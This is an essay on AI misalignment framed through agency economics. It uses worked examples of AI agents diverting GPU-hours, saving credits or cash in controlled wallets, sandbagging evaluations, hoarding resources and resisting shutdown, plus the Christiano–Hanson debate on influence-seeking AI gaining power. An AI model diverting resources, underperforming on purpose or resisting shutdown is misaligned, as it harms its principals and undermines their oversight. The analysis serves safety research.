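# Deadweight loss and rent capture as two forms of AI misalignment

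## What do economists mean by deadweight loss, rent and agency cost?

An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what the people who deploy it want. Misaligned AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, can harm those people in two ways. An agent that runs a company's servers might leave half of them idling, so that the company pays for computing that benefits nobody. Or it might use the same servers to run a program of its own, in which case the company's bill is the same but the agent gets the program's results. Misalignment is wasteful when the principal (the party that delegates the task) loses value and the agent gains no resource it can use later, and rent-capturing when the agent ends up controlling resources that it can keep and use later. Both labels adapt terms from economics, but neither is settled usage, and alignment researchers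 in the nearest debate use the terms "agency failure" and "agency rents" instead.

### Delegation and hidden action

In an agency relationship, as *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines it, a principal hires an agent by contract to do a job and leaves some of the decisions to the agent. Shareholders and managers have this relationship, as do house sellers and estate agents. If both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always choose what the principal would have chosen.

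Paying for good conduct would solve the problem if the principal could see it, but often the principal sees only the result, which depends partly on luck. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016), a survey of the theory, explains that the contract cannot simply require effort because no court could tell whether the agent had supplied it. The principal can only tie pay to outcomes, and the contract then has to satisfy two conditions. The agent must do at least as well by signing as by going elsewhere (the participation constraint), and the effort the principal wants must be the agent's own best choice given the pay on offer (the incentive constraint).

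### Value that vanishes and value that moves

The textbook case of deadweight loss is monopoly. When a single seller raises its price above the competitive level, some customers keep buying and pay more. The seller gains exactly what they lose, so economists class this part as a transfer. Other customers switch to a substitute that suits them less well, and nobody gains what they lose. Economists call this second loss deadweight loss because it is value that could have been produced but that no one receives.

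*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) illustrates deadweight loss with a theft. A thief takes three radios from a house and drops one on the way out, breaking it. The broken radio corresponds to deadweight loss, while the other two have only changed hands. Posner adds that stolen goods may be worth less to the thief than to the victim. If a radio was worth 50 to its owner and is worth 20 to the thief, the theft transfers 20 and destroys 30. Many real losses are likewise part transfer and part deadweight loss.

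Econlib's biographical entry *Gordon Tullock* defines rent as what producers get minus the minimum for which they would have been willing to produce. A singer who would have performed for 1,000 and receives 5,000 earns a rent of 4,000. An agency rent is what an agent gains from a delegated task beyond the minimum needed to make it do the task. By itself, this rent is a transfer, because the agent gains what the principal loses.

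### The three parts of agency cost

Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of delegation into three parts:

- **Monitoring** is what the principal spends to keep the agent in line, through audits, budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes.
- **Bonding** is what the agent spends to guarantee its own good conduct. A manager might promise an outside audit, post a bond against malfeasance or accept contractual limits on what managers may decide.
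- **Residual loss** is the money value of what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions diverge from the best ones.

Monitoring and bonding consume resources. An auditor who spends a week on the accounts can't spend that week producing anything else, and a manager who has signed away certain powers will miss some profitable deals. These measures may be well worth their cost, but no one ends up with what they consume. Residual loss is harder to classify because part of what the principal loses may be a gain to the agent.

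Jensen and Meckling analyse at length an owner who runs a firm and then sells some of the shares. A sole owner bears the full cost of every dollar the firm spends on perquisites such as thick carpets or an unnecessarily large computer. After selling 5 per cent of the shares, the owner bears only 95 cents of each dollar, and so keeps spending until the last dollar buys just 95 cents' worth of enjoyment. By the same rule, a manager with a 10 per cent stake would keep spending until the last dollar bought 10 cents' worth. The extra spending is a transfer up to the amount the manager values it, and the rest is deadweight loss. The deadweight share grows as the manager's stake shrinks. Buyers who foresee this pay less for the shares, so the original owner bears the fall in the firm's value. The owner's loss of welfare is that fall minus what the extra perquisites are worth to the owner.

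Perquisites are probably not the main trouble. Jensen and Meckling think it likely that the most important conflict concerns effort: a manager with a small stake stops searching for new ventures, because finding and learning to run them is too much bother. The firm can then be worth far less than it might have been, and all the manager has gained is an easier life. Where the venture was valuable and the bother slight, nearly the whole loss is deadweight. (Research on public purchasing draws a related line between passive waste, which gives the decision maker no benefit, and active waste, which does.)

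Jensen and Meckling's model also leaves out a case that matters a good deal for AI. They assume that the manager cannot convert perquisites into general purchasing power at a constant price. As they acknowledge in a footnote, this excludes a manager who steals cash or marketable assets and loses only the commission of a fence (a dealer in stolen goods). Such theft is almost a pure transfer, and the thief can save the proceeds.

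Economists are also wary of calling agency costs wasteful. These costs look wasteful compared with a world in which agents comply for free, just as the price of iron ore looks wasteful compared with a world in which ore is free. To show that an arrangement is inefficient, a critic has to identify a feasible alternative that does better. Any figure for deadweight loss therefore depends on a benchmark. In models of hidden effort, the usual benchmark is a case in which the principal can see the agent's effort and pay for it directly.

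### A worked example

Suppose that a project pays 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 if not, so effort adds 40 to the expected return. The principal sees whether the project succeeds but not whether the agent made an effort. The agent has no savings, so its pay cannot fall below zero (economists call this limited liability), and it would earn nothing elsewhere. Both parties care only about average returns.

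The principal's best scheme pays nothing after a failure and some amount *w* after a success. If effort costs the agent *c*, the agent will make the effort when

0.8*w* − *c* ≥ 0.4*w*, that is, when *w* ≥ *c*/0.4.

Let effort cost 12. Pay on success must then be at least 30. The agent expects 0.8 × 30 = 24, of which 12 covers the effort and 12 is rent. The principal expects 0.8 × 70 = 56, more than the 40 it would expect from paying nothing and getting no effort. So the agent makes the effort, as it would if the principal could see it. Together the two parties get 80 − 12 = 68, the most the project can yield, so the agent's rent does not reduce the total value.

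If effort instead costs 22, pay on success must be at least 55, which would leave the principal 0.8 × 45 = 36. The principal still gets 40 by paying nothing, so it does better not to buy the effort, and the agent earns no rent. The effort would have added 40 at a cost of 22, so the deadweight loss is 18.

| | Effort costs 12 | Effort costs 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on success needed for effort | 30 | 55 |
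| Principal's expected return with effort | 56 | 36 |
| Principal's expected return without effort | 40 | 40 |
| Agent's rent | 12 | 0 |
| Deadweight loss | 0 | 18 |

The switch from rent to deadweight loss comes when effort costs 20. Up to that point, the rent equals the cost of the effort. Between 20 and 40, the rent is zero and the deadweight loss is 40 minus the cost. Above 40, the effort is not worth having even for a principal who sees everything. The same model therefore yields pure rent or pure deadweight loss depending on the cost of effort, which the principal may not know. Compared with a world where effort is visible, the principal is 12 short when effort costs 12 and 18 short when it costs 22, but can't tell from the size of the shortfall whether anyone has the money.

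The rent exists because pay cannot go below zero. If the principal could fine the agent 12 after a failure and pay it 18 after a success, the difference in pay would still be 30 and the agent would still make the effort, but its expected pay would be 12. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo explain that when there are limits on what the agent can be made to pay or receive, the principal may have to trade off incentives against extra rents.

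Monitoring lowers total surplus in one case and raises it in the other. Suppose an inspection costing 10 reveals the agent's effort. When effort costs 12, the principal will buy the inspection, pay the agent 12 and keep 58 instead of 56. The agent loses its rent of 12, which had been a harmless transfer, but the principal gains only 2 because the inspection uses up the other 10. When effort costs 22, the same inspection takes the principal from 40 to 48 and leaves the agent no worse off, so total surplus rises by 8.

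### When competition eats the rent

A rent can turn into waste if people spend resources trying to win it. In the 1950s and early 1960s, economists measured the social cost of monopoly by its deadweight loss alone, and their estimates were tiny. Arnold Harberger's estimate for the United States was about 0.1 per cent of gross national product. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, revisits the objection he first published in 1967. If a firm could earn a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force its competitors out of the industry, it would spend the money. Its accounts, properly kept, would then show a profit of $1, and an economist looking for large monopoly profits would find none, because the firm had already spent nearly all of the gain on winning it. Similarly, stolen goods are a transfer, but the time thieves spend stealing and the money householders spend on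 locks are waste.

Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) introduced the term "rent-seeking" in a study of countries where importers needed scarce government licences. Where officials allotted licences in proportion to a firm's capacity, firms had reason to build plant they would not use. Where officials shared licences among all applicants, too many small importers set up in business. Bribes also waste resources indirectly, even though they look like simple transfers, because the prospect of receiving them leads people to spend extra years in education or wait unemployed for a government post.

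Krueger also shows how large the waste can be. In her model, people leave farming for the import trade until average income in the trade, counting those who fail to get a licence, falls to the farm wage. Suppose the farm wage is 10, distributing the permitted imports takes 100 workers, and the trade earns 1,500. Those workers cost 1,000, so the rent is 500. But people keep joining the trade until it has 150 people earning an average of 10. The 50 who are not needed could have earned 500 on farms, which equals the rent. This loss comes on top of the ordinary deadweight loss from restricting imports.

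Krueger put the value of all such rents in India in 1964 at 7.3 per cent of national income, and the rents from import licences alone in Turkey in 1968 at about 15 per cent of gross national product. These figures measure the size of the rents, which equals the waste only if competition used up the whole amount. The conditions for that are strict. In Posner's version, contestants must keep spending until the expected profit is zero, and none of them may have a cost advantage that lets it keep a surplus. The economist David Henderson points out in an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking that Krueger did not estimate what share of the rents was spent competing for them, and that Tullock himself tentatively concluded in 1993 that spending on rent-seeking in democracies is not very large. Complete dissipation is best read as a limiting case, because some contestants may keep part of the rent, and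 an insider who can take it without a contest keeps all of it.

### What an AI agent has in place of wages

An AI agent draws no salary, so the pay in these models needs a counterpart. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour and so shapes what it learns to do. Reward resembles pay as an incentive, though Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentive design, monitoring or enforcement will work as well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. But a worker can also save or spend a wage, which an AI agent cannot do with a reward score. An AI agent could instead accumulate computing capacity, money in an account it controls, access to systems, running copies of itself, and influence over the people who make decisions. Alignment researchers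 dispute whether ordinary delegation would leave AI agents holding much of this. A high score on a task is no evidence either way, since an agent can earn one without acquiring any of these things.

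## When does a misaligned AI agent waste resources, and when does it capture them?

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 GPU-hours to analyse its sales data. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.) The agent spends 700 hours on the analysis. The company could have earned $2 from each of the other 300, so it is $600 short, whichever of these happened:

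- The agent repeated a failing step until the 300 hours ran out.
- It spent them raising its score on an automated test of its work, and the analysis got no better.
- It saved them as credits that it can redeem later.
- It sold them and put the money in an account it controls.
- It gave them to a supplier it favours, which ran its own jobs on them.

### Where the missing value goes

The shortfall always divides into four parts:

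principal's shortfall = value destroyed + value the agent consumed + value the agent still controls + value passed to third parties

The shortfall is the gap between what the principal got and what an equally capable agent would have produced by doing as the principal wanted. The agent in the comparison must be equally capable because honest work often fails. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that delegate computing capacity to AI agents, and does not count a failed attempt at debugging as diversion (use of delegated resources for anything the principal did not authorise). An attempt that was worth making belongs among the 700 hours even if it failed. The repeated step is waste if the agent could have stopped but had no reason to stop. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) attributes this kind of waste in groups of coding agents to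 the agents having no signal of what their actions cost.

The sum also needs rules for valuing each part. Resources that the agent controls or third parties receive count at the price they would sell for. Resources the agent consumed count at their cost to the principal, because what it gained from them, such as a test score, can't be sold. Whatever remains is value destroyed. If the agent can get only $1.50 an hour for the hours it sells, it ends up with $450 and the sale destroys $150, just as the theft in Posner's example destroys part of a radio's value because the thief values it less than its owner did.

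| What the agent did with 300 hours | Destroyed | Consumed | Controlled | Passed on | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a failing step | $600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wasteful |
| Raised a test score | 0 | $600 | 0 | 0 | Wasteful |
| Saved credits | 0 | 0 | $600 | 0 | Rent-capturing |
| Sold them for money | $150 | 0 | $450 | 0 | Rent-capturing |
| Gave them to a supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | $600 | Wasteful |

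Misalignment is rent-capturing when it leaves something in the "controlled" column, because the agent can use only those things later. All other misalignment is wasteful, even when someone benefits, so wasteful misalignment is a wider category than deadweight loss. For example, the agent got something out of the test score, but nothing it can use later. The supplier gained what the company lost, which economists would call a transfer. That case is wasteful only in the sense that the agent has nothing left to use, and it may not be wasteful even in that sense if the supplier now owes the agent a favour.

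Agency rent does not correspond exactly to the "controlled" column either. If an agent would have done the analysis without any inducement, both the test score and the money are rents to it, just as an easy life is a rent to a manager who would have worked without it. Economists who study taxation often define a household's income as its consumption plus the change in its net worth. By that measure, the agent that raised its score and the agent that saved credits had the same income, but only the agent that saved credits is richer.

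Some writing on AI agents treats waste and capture as a single loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Jensen and Meckling's residual loss as value destroyed. This fits its example of an agent that is told to resolve support tickets quickly and closes them unresolved, since nobody gains what the customers lost, but it doesn't fit the agent with $450 in its account, because that money still exists.

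A company that watches only its own bills can also miss rent capture. Suppose the company had no use for the 300 hours and a policy against reselling them, so they would have lapsed. If the agent sells them anyway, the shortfall is zero, but the agent still controls $450. Value destroyed is then minus $450, which means the agent has created value and kept all of it.

### What it takes to control a resource

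A resource counts as controlled if the agent can hold it, keep it after the task ends, and convert it to other uses, and if the agent is disposed to use it.

An agent can hold money by controlling it in practice, without legal title. The $450 still legally belongs to the company, just as stolen cash still belongs to its owner. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), agents with digital wallets may be able to move money, but existing US law cannot hold them responsible when something goes wrong. With cryptocurrency, whoever has the secret keys controls the funds and needs no account in the name of a verified human (*Self-Sovereign Agent*, 2026). The sums can be large. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) reports that an agent called Terminal of Truths promoted a token in its wallet until the holding was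 worth more than $1 million.

Computing capacity is harder to keep than money because nobody can store an idle hour on a chip. To keep anything from the 300 hours, the agent has to turn them into something that lasts, such as credits, cash or a trained model. It also has to prevent its operator from shutting it down or taking those assets back. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, argues that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous, since operators may still shut down the model or the servers it depends on. If the company can close the account and take back the credits, the agent controls them only until the company does so. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a design that would remove this dependence on the operator, in which payments go straight to the agent's own wallet and the agent uses them to buy computing and storage and to build up reserves.

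Cash differs from the thick carpets in Jensen and Meckling's example because a manager can exchange it for other things he wants. For an AI agent, computing capacity is itself close to general purchasing power. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that every AI agent needs computing capacity whatever its goals are, and that more of it allows larger groups of copies, more steps of reasoning and more memory. An AI agent can therefore directly use credits that buy only computing, while a human thief would have to resell them. Credits that can run only the company's sales software are of little use to either.

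Many of the resources an agent can reach have no obvious price. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the resources of AI agents into six categories: computing infrastructure, credentials and permissions, quotas and budgets, identity and trust, information, and communication channels. A quota for one service may be worthless elsewhere, while a trusted identity or a place in an approval process could give the agent many kinds of further access. Anyone who enters such resources in the "controlled" column will have to estimate their worth.

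The last condition is that the agent is disposed to use the resource. A billing error could leave 300 credits in an agent's account that no version of the agent would ever touch, and those credits would not change what it does. Being disposed to use a resource means only that the agent would use it when doing so served its goals. Arbel and colleagues take the same behavioural approach to goals in general, and set aside whether AI systems are conscious.

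### Benefiting without accumulating

Whether an agent benefits and whether it accumulates resources are separate questions, and Pinter's model shows that they can have different answers. The agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. It values both the firm's expected profit and a score from the unauthorised task. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants, but the owner would not pay for it.

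Pinter lets the score rise with the logarithm of the capacity diverted, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. With figures to suit the running example, and ignoring the wider economic risks in the model, an agent that diverts *b* hours maximises

2(1,000 − *b*) + 800 ln(1 + *b*/100).

The first part is profit at $2 an hour, and the second is the value the agent places on its score. When *b* is zero, diverting an hour adds 8 to the score's value and costs $2 of profit, so the agent diverts it. At *b* = 300, another hour would add 800/400 = 2, which equals the lost profit, so the agent stops. It then values its score at 800 ln 4, or about 1,109, and has given up $600 in profit, so it is about 509 better off by its own objective.

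But the agent owns nothing, because it can neither save nor spend a score. When Pinter extends the model over many periods, households accumulate AI capacity by saving, but the agents do not. Consumed benefit should be counted at its cost to the principal, because counting it at the agent's valuation of 1,109 would put value destroyed at minus 509, implying that gaming a test created value.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes several agents that would benefit in this way. One wants high reward on the current training episode, and another cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. Neither has a reason to save credits for a later task unless saving raises its reward now. The essay contrasts them with schemers, which do well in training to gain influence later that they can use for some further goal.

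A "deployment influence seeker" is a borderline case between wasting resources and capturing them. It values being selected for use by developers for its own sake, even if that means a lower reward, so its motive resembles that of an agent that values a test score. But deployment usually brings access to data, tools and computing capacity, and the agent is disposed to use whatever helps it stay deployed. If it can keep that access and use it for this purpose, it is capturing resources, even if its ambitions are modest.

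An agent can also accumulate resources without benefiting from them. For example, a faulty routine might move spare credits into a reserve at the end of each job, with no effect on anything the agent values. Whether this is capture depends on whether a later run would draw on the reserve. The test score and the stolen money would both count as active waste, because the agent benefits from each.

### Hard cases

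*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations. If an agent does 700 hours' worth of work in 1,000 hours to look less capable than it is, the missing work, worth $600, is wasted. A worker who slacks may gain some rest, but the agent does not save the effort it withholds.

The agent may still gain something by sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions with a note saying the questions were a proxy for dangerous capabilities. They then trained the model on synthetic documents teaching it that evaluators would penalise high scores. Sandbagging rose from 43 per cent of questions to 96 per cent, which suggests that expected penalties can drive the behaviour. If a high score would have led the company to withdraw some of the agent's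 permissions, the agent has used a low score to keep them. Those permissions belong in the "controlled" column if they meet the four conditions. The company's shortfall is then more than $600, because it has also left in place access it would have removed.

**Hoarding for the assigned task.** An agent might set aside the 300 hours in case the analysis overruns. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats power-seeking as a sub-goal of this kind: the system acquires power in ways its designers did not intend, in order to do better at the objective they gave it. If the agent releases the hours when the analysis is finished, the company has lost only what other jobs could have done with them in the meantime. But some tasks never finish. An agent told to keep a sales forecast as accurate as possible can always find a use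 for more computing capacity, so its reserve may become permanent. If the company can't get that reserve back when it asks, the agent has captured it, even though it intends to use all of it on the company's forecast.

When an agent shuts down after each run, whether it wastes or captures resources depends on what survives the shutdown. If it saves 300 credits but leaves no record of them, the credits are wasted. If it writes the account details to a memory file that the next run reads, and the next run has the same goals, the two runs count as one agent for this purpose, and that agent controls the credits. If the next run reads the file but has different goals, the first run has in effect given the credits to a third party. Resources could also remain under the control of a legal entity after every instance that ran it had gone. The "A-corp", which Arbel and colleagues propose for AI agents,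 would hold property in its own name and continue to exist in this way.

Suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of the agent and each puts 0.3 of a GPU-hour into a common pool. No copy has taken enough for anyone to notice, but the pool holds 300 hours. Whether one agent has captured them depends on how the copies' goals relate. Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins. The law should treat the twins as two agents if neither cares what happens to the other. But if both are content whenever either gets what she wants, it should treat them as one, because punishing only one of them achieves nothing.

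By the same reasoning, an evaluator should add up the holdings of copies that share a goal, even if each has its own wallet. Copies that care only about their own tasks are more like unrelated agents with access to the same resources. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that one reward-seeking instance would report another if reporting earned it a reward. There is little evidence on which description fits current models. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more after reading that the computer held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. But the same message told the models that they would never run again, which might be enough to explain the increased resistance.

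**Gains that go to the developer.** *Self-Sovereign Agent* considers an arrangement in which each copy of an agent has a private wallet and shares a second wallet with its developer. When the private balance passes a threshold, the copy pays part of the surplus into the shared wallet as a kind of tax. Suppose the agent sells the company's hours for $450, keeps $300 and pays $150 into the shared wallet. The agent controls the $300, but the $150 has gone to a third party unless the agent can also spend from the shared wallet without the developer's consent.

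If the developer designed the agent to divert customers' resources, the agent is doing what the developer wants, and the company using it is the victim of ordinary fraud carried out with an AI system. The agent is still misaligned with the company, but the agent itself has captured only the resources it can keep from both the company and the developer.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Control comes in degrees, so a critic might conclude that waste and capture are just two ends of a scale. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that agents should not have the unilateral control that comes with a wallet's key. It recommends delegated authority instead, with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients, human approval above a threshold and emergency revocation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, uses "digital wallet" for everything from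 accounts an agent holds directly to payment credentials delegated to it. An agent with a capped, revocable credential has some control, but less than an agent with a key.

The critic is right about control, and the accounts can reflect it. Suppose there is an even chance that the company will cancel the agent's $600 of credits before the agent can redeem them, and that only two thirds of any surviving credits can be used for anything besides the company's sales software. The agent can then expect to control 600 × ½ × ⅔ = $200. The company can expect to recover $300, and the remaining $100 will be in credits that are useless to the agent. The factors multiply because control requires all of them, so if any one is zero, the agent controls nothing. Huang and colleagues multiply their scores for misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring for the same reason.

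A single scale would still mislead, because it would show the proportion captured but not the amount. An agent that costs its principal $1 million and keeps 1 per cent wastes almost all of that money, yet it ends up with $10,000. The agent that saved credits kept everything it took and has $600. The amount matters more than the proportion for judging what an agent could do next.

The classification also depends on the date. If the agent with $450 spends it next week on more failing loops, the money moves from "controlled" to "destroyed". Movement toward control is more troubling. For example, a test score starts as a consumed benefit but becomes access if it leads the company to deploy the agent more widely.

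### Does intent matter more than possession?

Law and common sense both treat a thief differently from someone who receives money through a bank error. On this view, what an AI agent is trying to do matters much more than what is in its account. An agent that plans to escape oversight but doesn't yet have any resources seems more alarming than one with $450 and no plans.

The definition already includes intent, since an agent does not count as controlling a resource it is not disposed to use. Intent can't replace the other conditions, because an agent can do little with a plan it has no means to carry out. But a resource can be dangerous without an elaborate motive. Arbel and colleagues point out that control of an agent's resources can influence it even if it doesn't care about its own existence or fear punishment. The agent only needs to be able to recognise that it will fail without them.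 The same assumption explains why an agent with an innocent goal might defend a store of credits.

An AI agent's intentions may also change while it keeps its resources. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that agents with short-term, selfish motives could acquire ambitious ones during deployment. A single instance might adopt a long-term goal, perhaps by chance, and spread it to others through persistent memory or shared context. Redwood Research presents this as speculation, but if it happened, the ambitious instances could use whatever the harmless ones had saved.

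Outsiders can also use an agent's resources. Zeng and colleagues tested whether attackers could get agents to spend resources on the attackers' behalf without handing the resources over. In simulated environments, the attacks succeeded on average between 70.0 and 89.6 per cent of the time, depending on the underlying model, and far more often than attempts to obtain the same resources directly. The agents in these tests had no plan to enrich themselves or anyone else. Zeng and colleagues conclude that checking whether an action is permitted is not enough, and that a resource's owner, its allowed purpose and its actual beneficiary also have to match.

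Intent is also the hardest of the four conditions to observe. Account records can show that an agent has $450, that the account will stay open after the task and that the money is free to spend. Until someone can establish what the agent intends to do with the money, it is prudent to record the $450 as under the agent's control.

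## Could ordinary agency rents make AI systems powerful?

An AI agent that keeps $450 from one job has little power. In 2019 and 2020, alignment researchers argued with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI systems as a group could become powerful by keeping ordinary amounts from ordinary work. They disagreed partly about what the researchers were claiming.

### Christiano's two-part story

The argument began with *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has led alignment work at OpenAI. Christiano doubts that catastrophe will come from a single malicious system that surprises its creators. He describes two ways that a world that has already deployed AI widely could fail.

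In Part I, people get what they can measure. Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help him work out whether she would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning widens the gap between these tasks because it can search through far more strategies. Police forces learn to reduce complaints instead of crime, and companies learn to raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while, people repair these measures as they fail. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct, and people lose the ability to steer their society, even though they have been getting richer.

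Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence for any reason will perform well in order to get it. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Training changes systems gradually, so it may give them roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But once influence-seeking systems exist, tests may not remove them, because rewarding systems for seeming trustworthy trains them to seem trustworthy whether or not they are.

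Influence-seeking AI systems start by being useful. They earn money for themselves and their owners, and give advice good enough that people consult them more. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off failures in many automated systems at once. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards.

### Hanson's objection

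Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this fear does not fit the large economic literature on agents. He explained that an agent earns "agency rents" when neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything it knows and does. "Agency failure" means that the principal gets less of what it wants because the relationship is difficult, even if the agent earns nothing extra. The hidden-effort example produced a rent when effort was a small burden on the agent and agency failure when it was a large one.

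Hanson found it easy to believe that losses from agency failure and the rents agents earn grow roughly in proportion to activity. If people delegate twice as much and get twice the value from it, both would about double. More capable AI would then make people better off. As he read it, Christiano's story requires rents and failures to grow so much faster than output that people end up far worse off than they were without AI. Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support that. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and the rents in their models still tend to be modest.

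Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who hires people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He argues that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by hiring smarter advisers, or when all the available advisers become smarter, and he suspects that the child does better.

Hanson mentions a separate worry, that useful AI systems might earn income, save it and eventually own most capital. He calls this worry well known and says it isn't what Christiano fears. Christiano disagreed in the comments, saying the outcome he feared was not much different. Hanson was not persuaded, because Christiano's essay had described people getting what they measure instead of what they want, and machines learning to persuade them, which Hanson took to be agency problems, not changes in relative wealth.

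### Typical rents and later harm

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his story implied extremely high rents, and he said it did not. He compared AI to a rising China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms but gives them a competitor they may one day have to fight. Humanity has had no such competitor, and AI systems enriched by rents would be one. He added that people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their short-term wealth.

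On this reading, the argument has four premises:

1. AI agents earn some rents from the work people delegate to them.
2. They keep and save those rents.
3. Their savings eventually give them more influence over the future than people have.
4. They use that influence in ways people would not choose, possibly including violent conflict.

Economic models of agency are relevant only to the first of these. Carlier and Davidson describe an agent who uses her earnings to buy a gun and later shoots her employer. The employer is much worse off, but the shooting is not an agency rent. They concede that Hanson's interpretation was reasonable, since the essay's wording suggested that people would become worse off in absolute terms.

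Christiano could be right even if Hanson's scaling holds. Suppose delegated work yields 100 a year, of which AI agents keep 5 as rent. If activity and rents both double, people receive 190 instead of 95. Suppose they spend 180 of that and save 10, while the agents save all 10 of theirs. People's income has doubled, but AI systems own half of all new savings. People would still have their earlier savings, and the agents would have to stop their owners from taking the money to keep it.

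That last condition is demanding. Hanson likened AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what the slaves earned above subsistence. Christiano agreed that computers would not become rich just by being superhuman, and that any wealth they acquired would come from agency rents. Carlier and Davidson conclude that AI agents probably won't have much influence over the future if they can extract little or no rent. Carlier and Davidson find rents in both parts of Christiano's story, but a Part I system whose only goal is a high score on a proxy uses up its benefit at once and has nothing to save. Only the influence seekers of Part II would build up wealth from rents.

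### Would AI agents earn any rent?

Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents would inevitably extract some rents. Wei Dai, a regular participant in alignment debates, asked why agents competing for work wouldn't accept lower and lower pay until no rent remained. Dai also pointed to a standard model in which the principal's and agent's interests differ and monitoring is imperfect, yet the agent earns no rent. Carlier and Davidson changed their claim to say that AI agents "could" get some rents, and added that only something close to perfect competition would eliminate them. Dai still wanted a model in which imperfect monitoring produced the rent without help from some other advantage. They replied that a principal who could see shirking would punish it.

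Dai was right that imperfect monitoring alone does not create a rent. In the hidden-effort example, the rent also required a minimum level of pay for the agent. Competition does not remove that rent, because an agent who offered to work for less than 30 on success would have no reason to make the effort. Harsher penalties would remove it, so the rents of AI agents depend partly on how severely people can penalise them. A developer can retrain or delete a model, which no employer can do to a worker, but the threat affects the model's behaviour only if the model predicts it and is disposed to avoid it.

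Copying could lower or raise the rents AI agents earn. Carlier and Davidson expect more competition among AI agents than among workers, because copying a program is much easier than training a person. A principal might auction a task among otherwise identical agents and choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. Hanson's list of things that make agency harder includes agents being unusual and being able to coordinate easily. Although copies should earn lower rents because they are not unusual, they may find it easy to coordinate, and this should raise their rents because copies that shared a goal would gain nothing by underbidding one another.

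More basically, AI agents may not respond to incentives as economic agents do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that machine learning routinely leaves an agent's goals and behaviour opaque, so the agent can act differently from what economic theory predicts. An agent might pass up a rent that a human would take, or take one that nobody thought to guard against.

### Do smarter agents earn more?

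Hanson treats the modest rents in models of perfectly rational agents as a sign that intelligence does little harm. Christiano replies that those models make the principal perfectly rational too. Such a principal never accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than not delegating. In the hidden-effort example, it can always decline to pay for effort and expect 40. These models therefore can't show what happens when an agent outwits its principal.

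Christiano thought that economists would treat a gap in intelligence like a gap in information, which does make agency problems worse. Hanson answered that only gaps in certain kinds of information have this effect, such as what an agent knows about its own ability and effort. He saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of this information, and he asked for concrete models in which relative intelligence creates large agency problems.

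Few economic models have a principal who is less rational than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched the literature, consulted several contract theorists and found only two such papers. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could certainly write such models but had mostly been asking other questions. Hanson knew of some models with limited principals and said they did not show huge extra rents. Carlier and Davidson may have missed some models, because their post does not describe how they searched, as one reader complained. Even so, a handful of models is weak evidence for either side.

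Rents tend to be larger when a task is complex and opaque, because the principal has more trouble monitoring it. Rents could therefore also grow with capability if better AI leads people to hand over work they cannot check, even if intelligence has no direct effect on rents.

Christiano also replied to the example of the child monarch, arguing that the harm comes when the neighbouring king hires much smarter advisers, because competition between the kingdoms then becomes too complicated for the child to follow. The child has to defer to advisers more and more, and loses influence even if no adviser cheats. Hanson wanted a model of this too, since it is not obvious that two competitors both lose when the advisers available to them improve.

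Results in this field also depend heavily on the details of each model. In the hidden-effort example, doubling every sum of money doubles the rent, but doubling only the project's payoff leaves it unchanged. Carlier and Davidson quote a textbook passage saying that economists can prove very few general results about the best form of incentive contract. They infer that nobody should expect a single answer to how large AI agents' rents will be. Hanson's proportional scaling is therefore a reasonable guess that has not been established.

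### Actions the principal has not thought of

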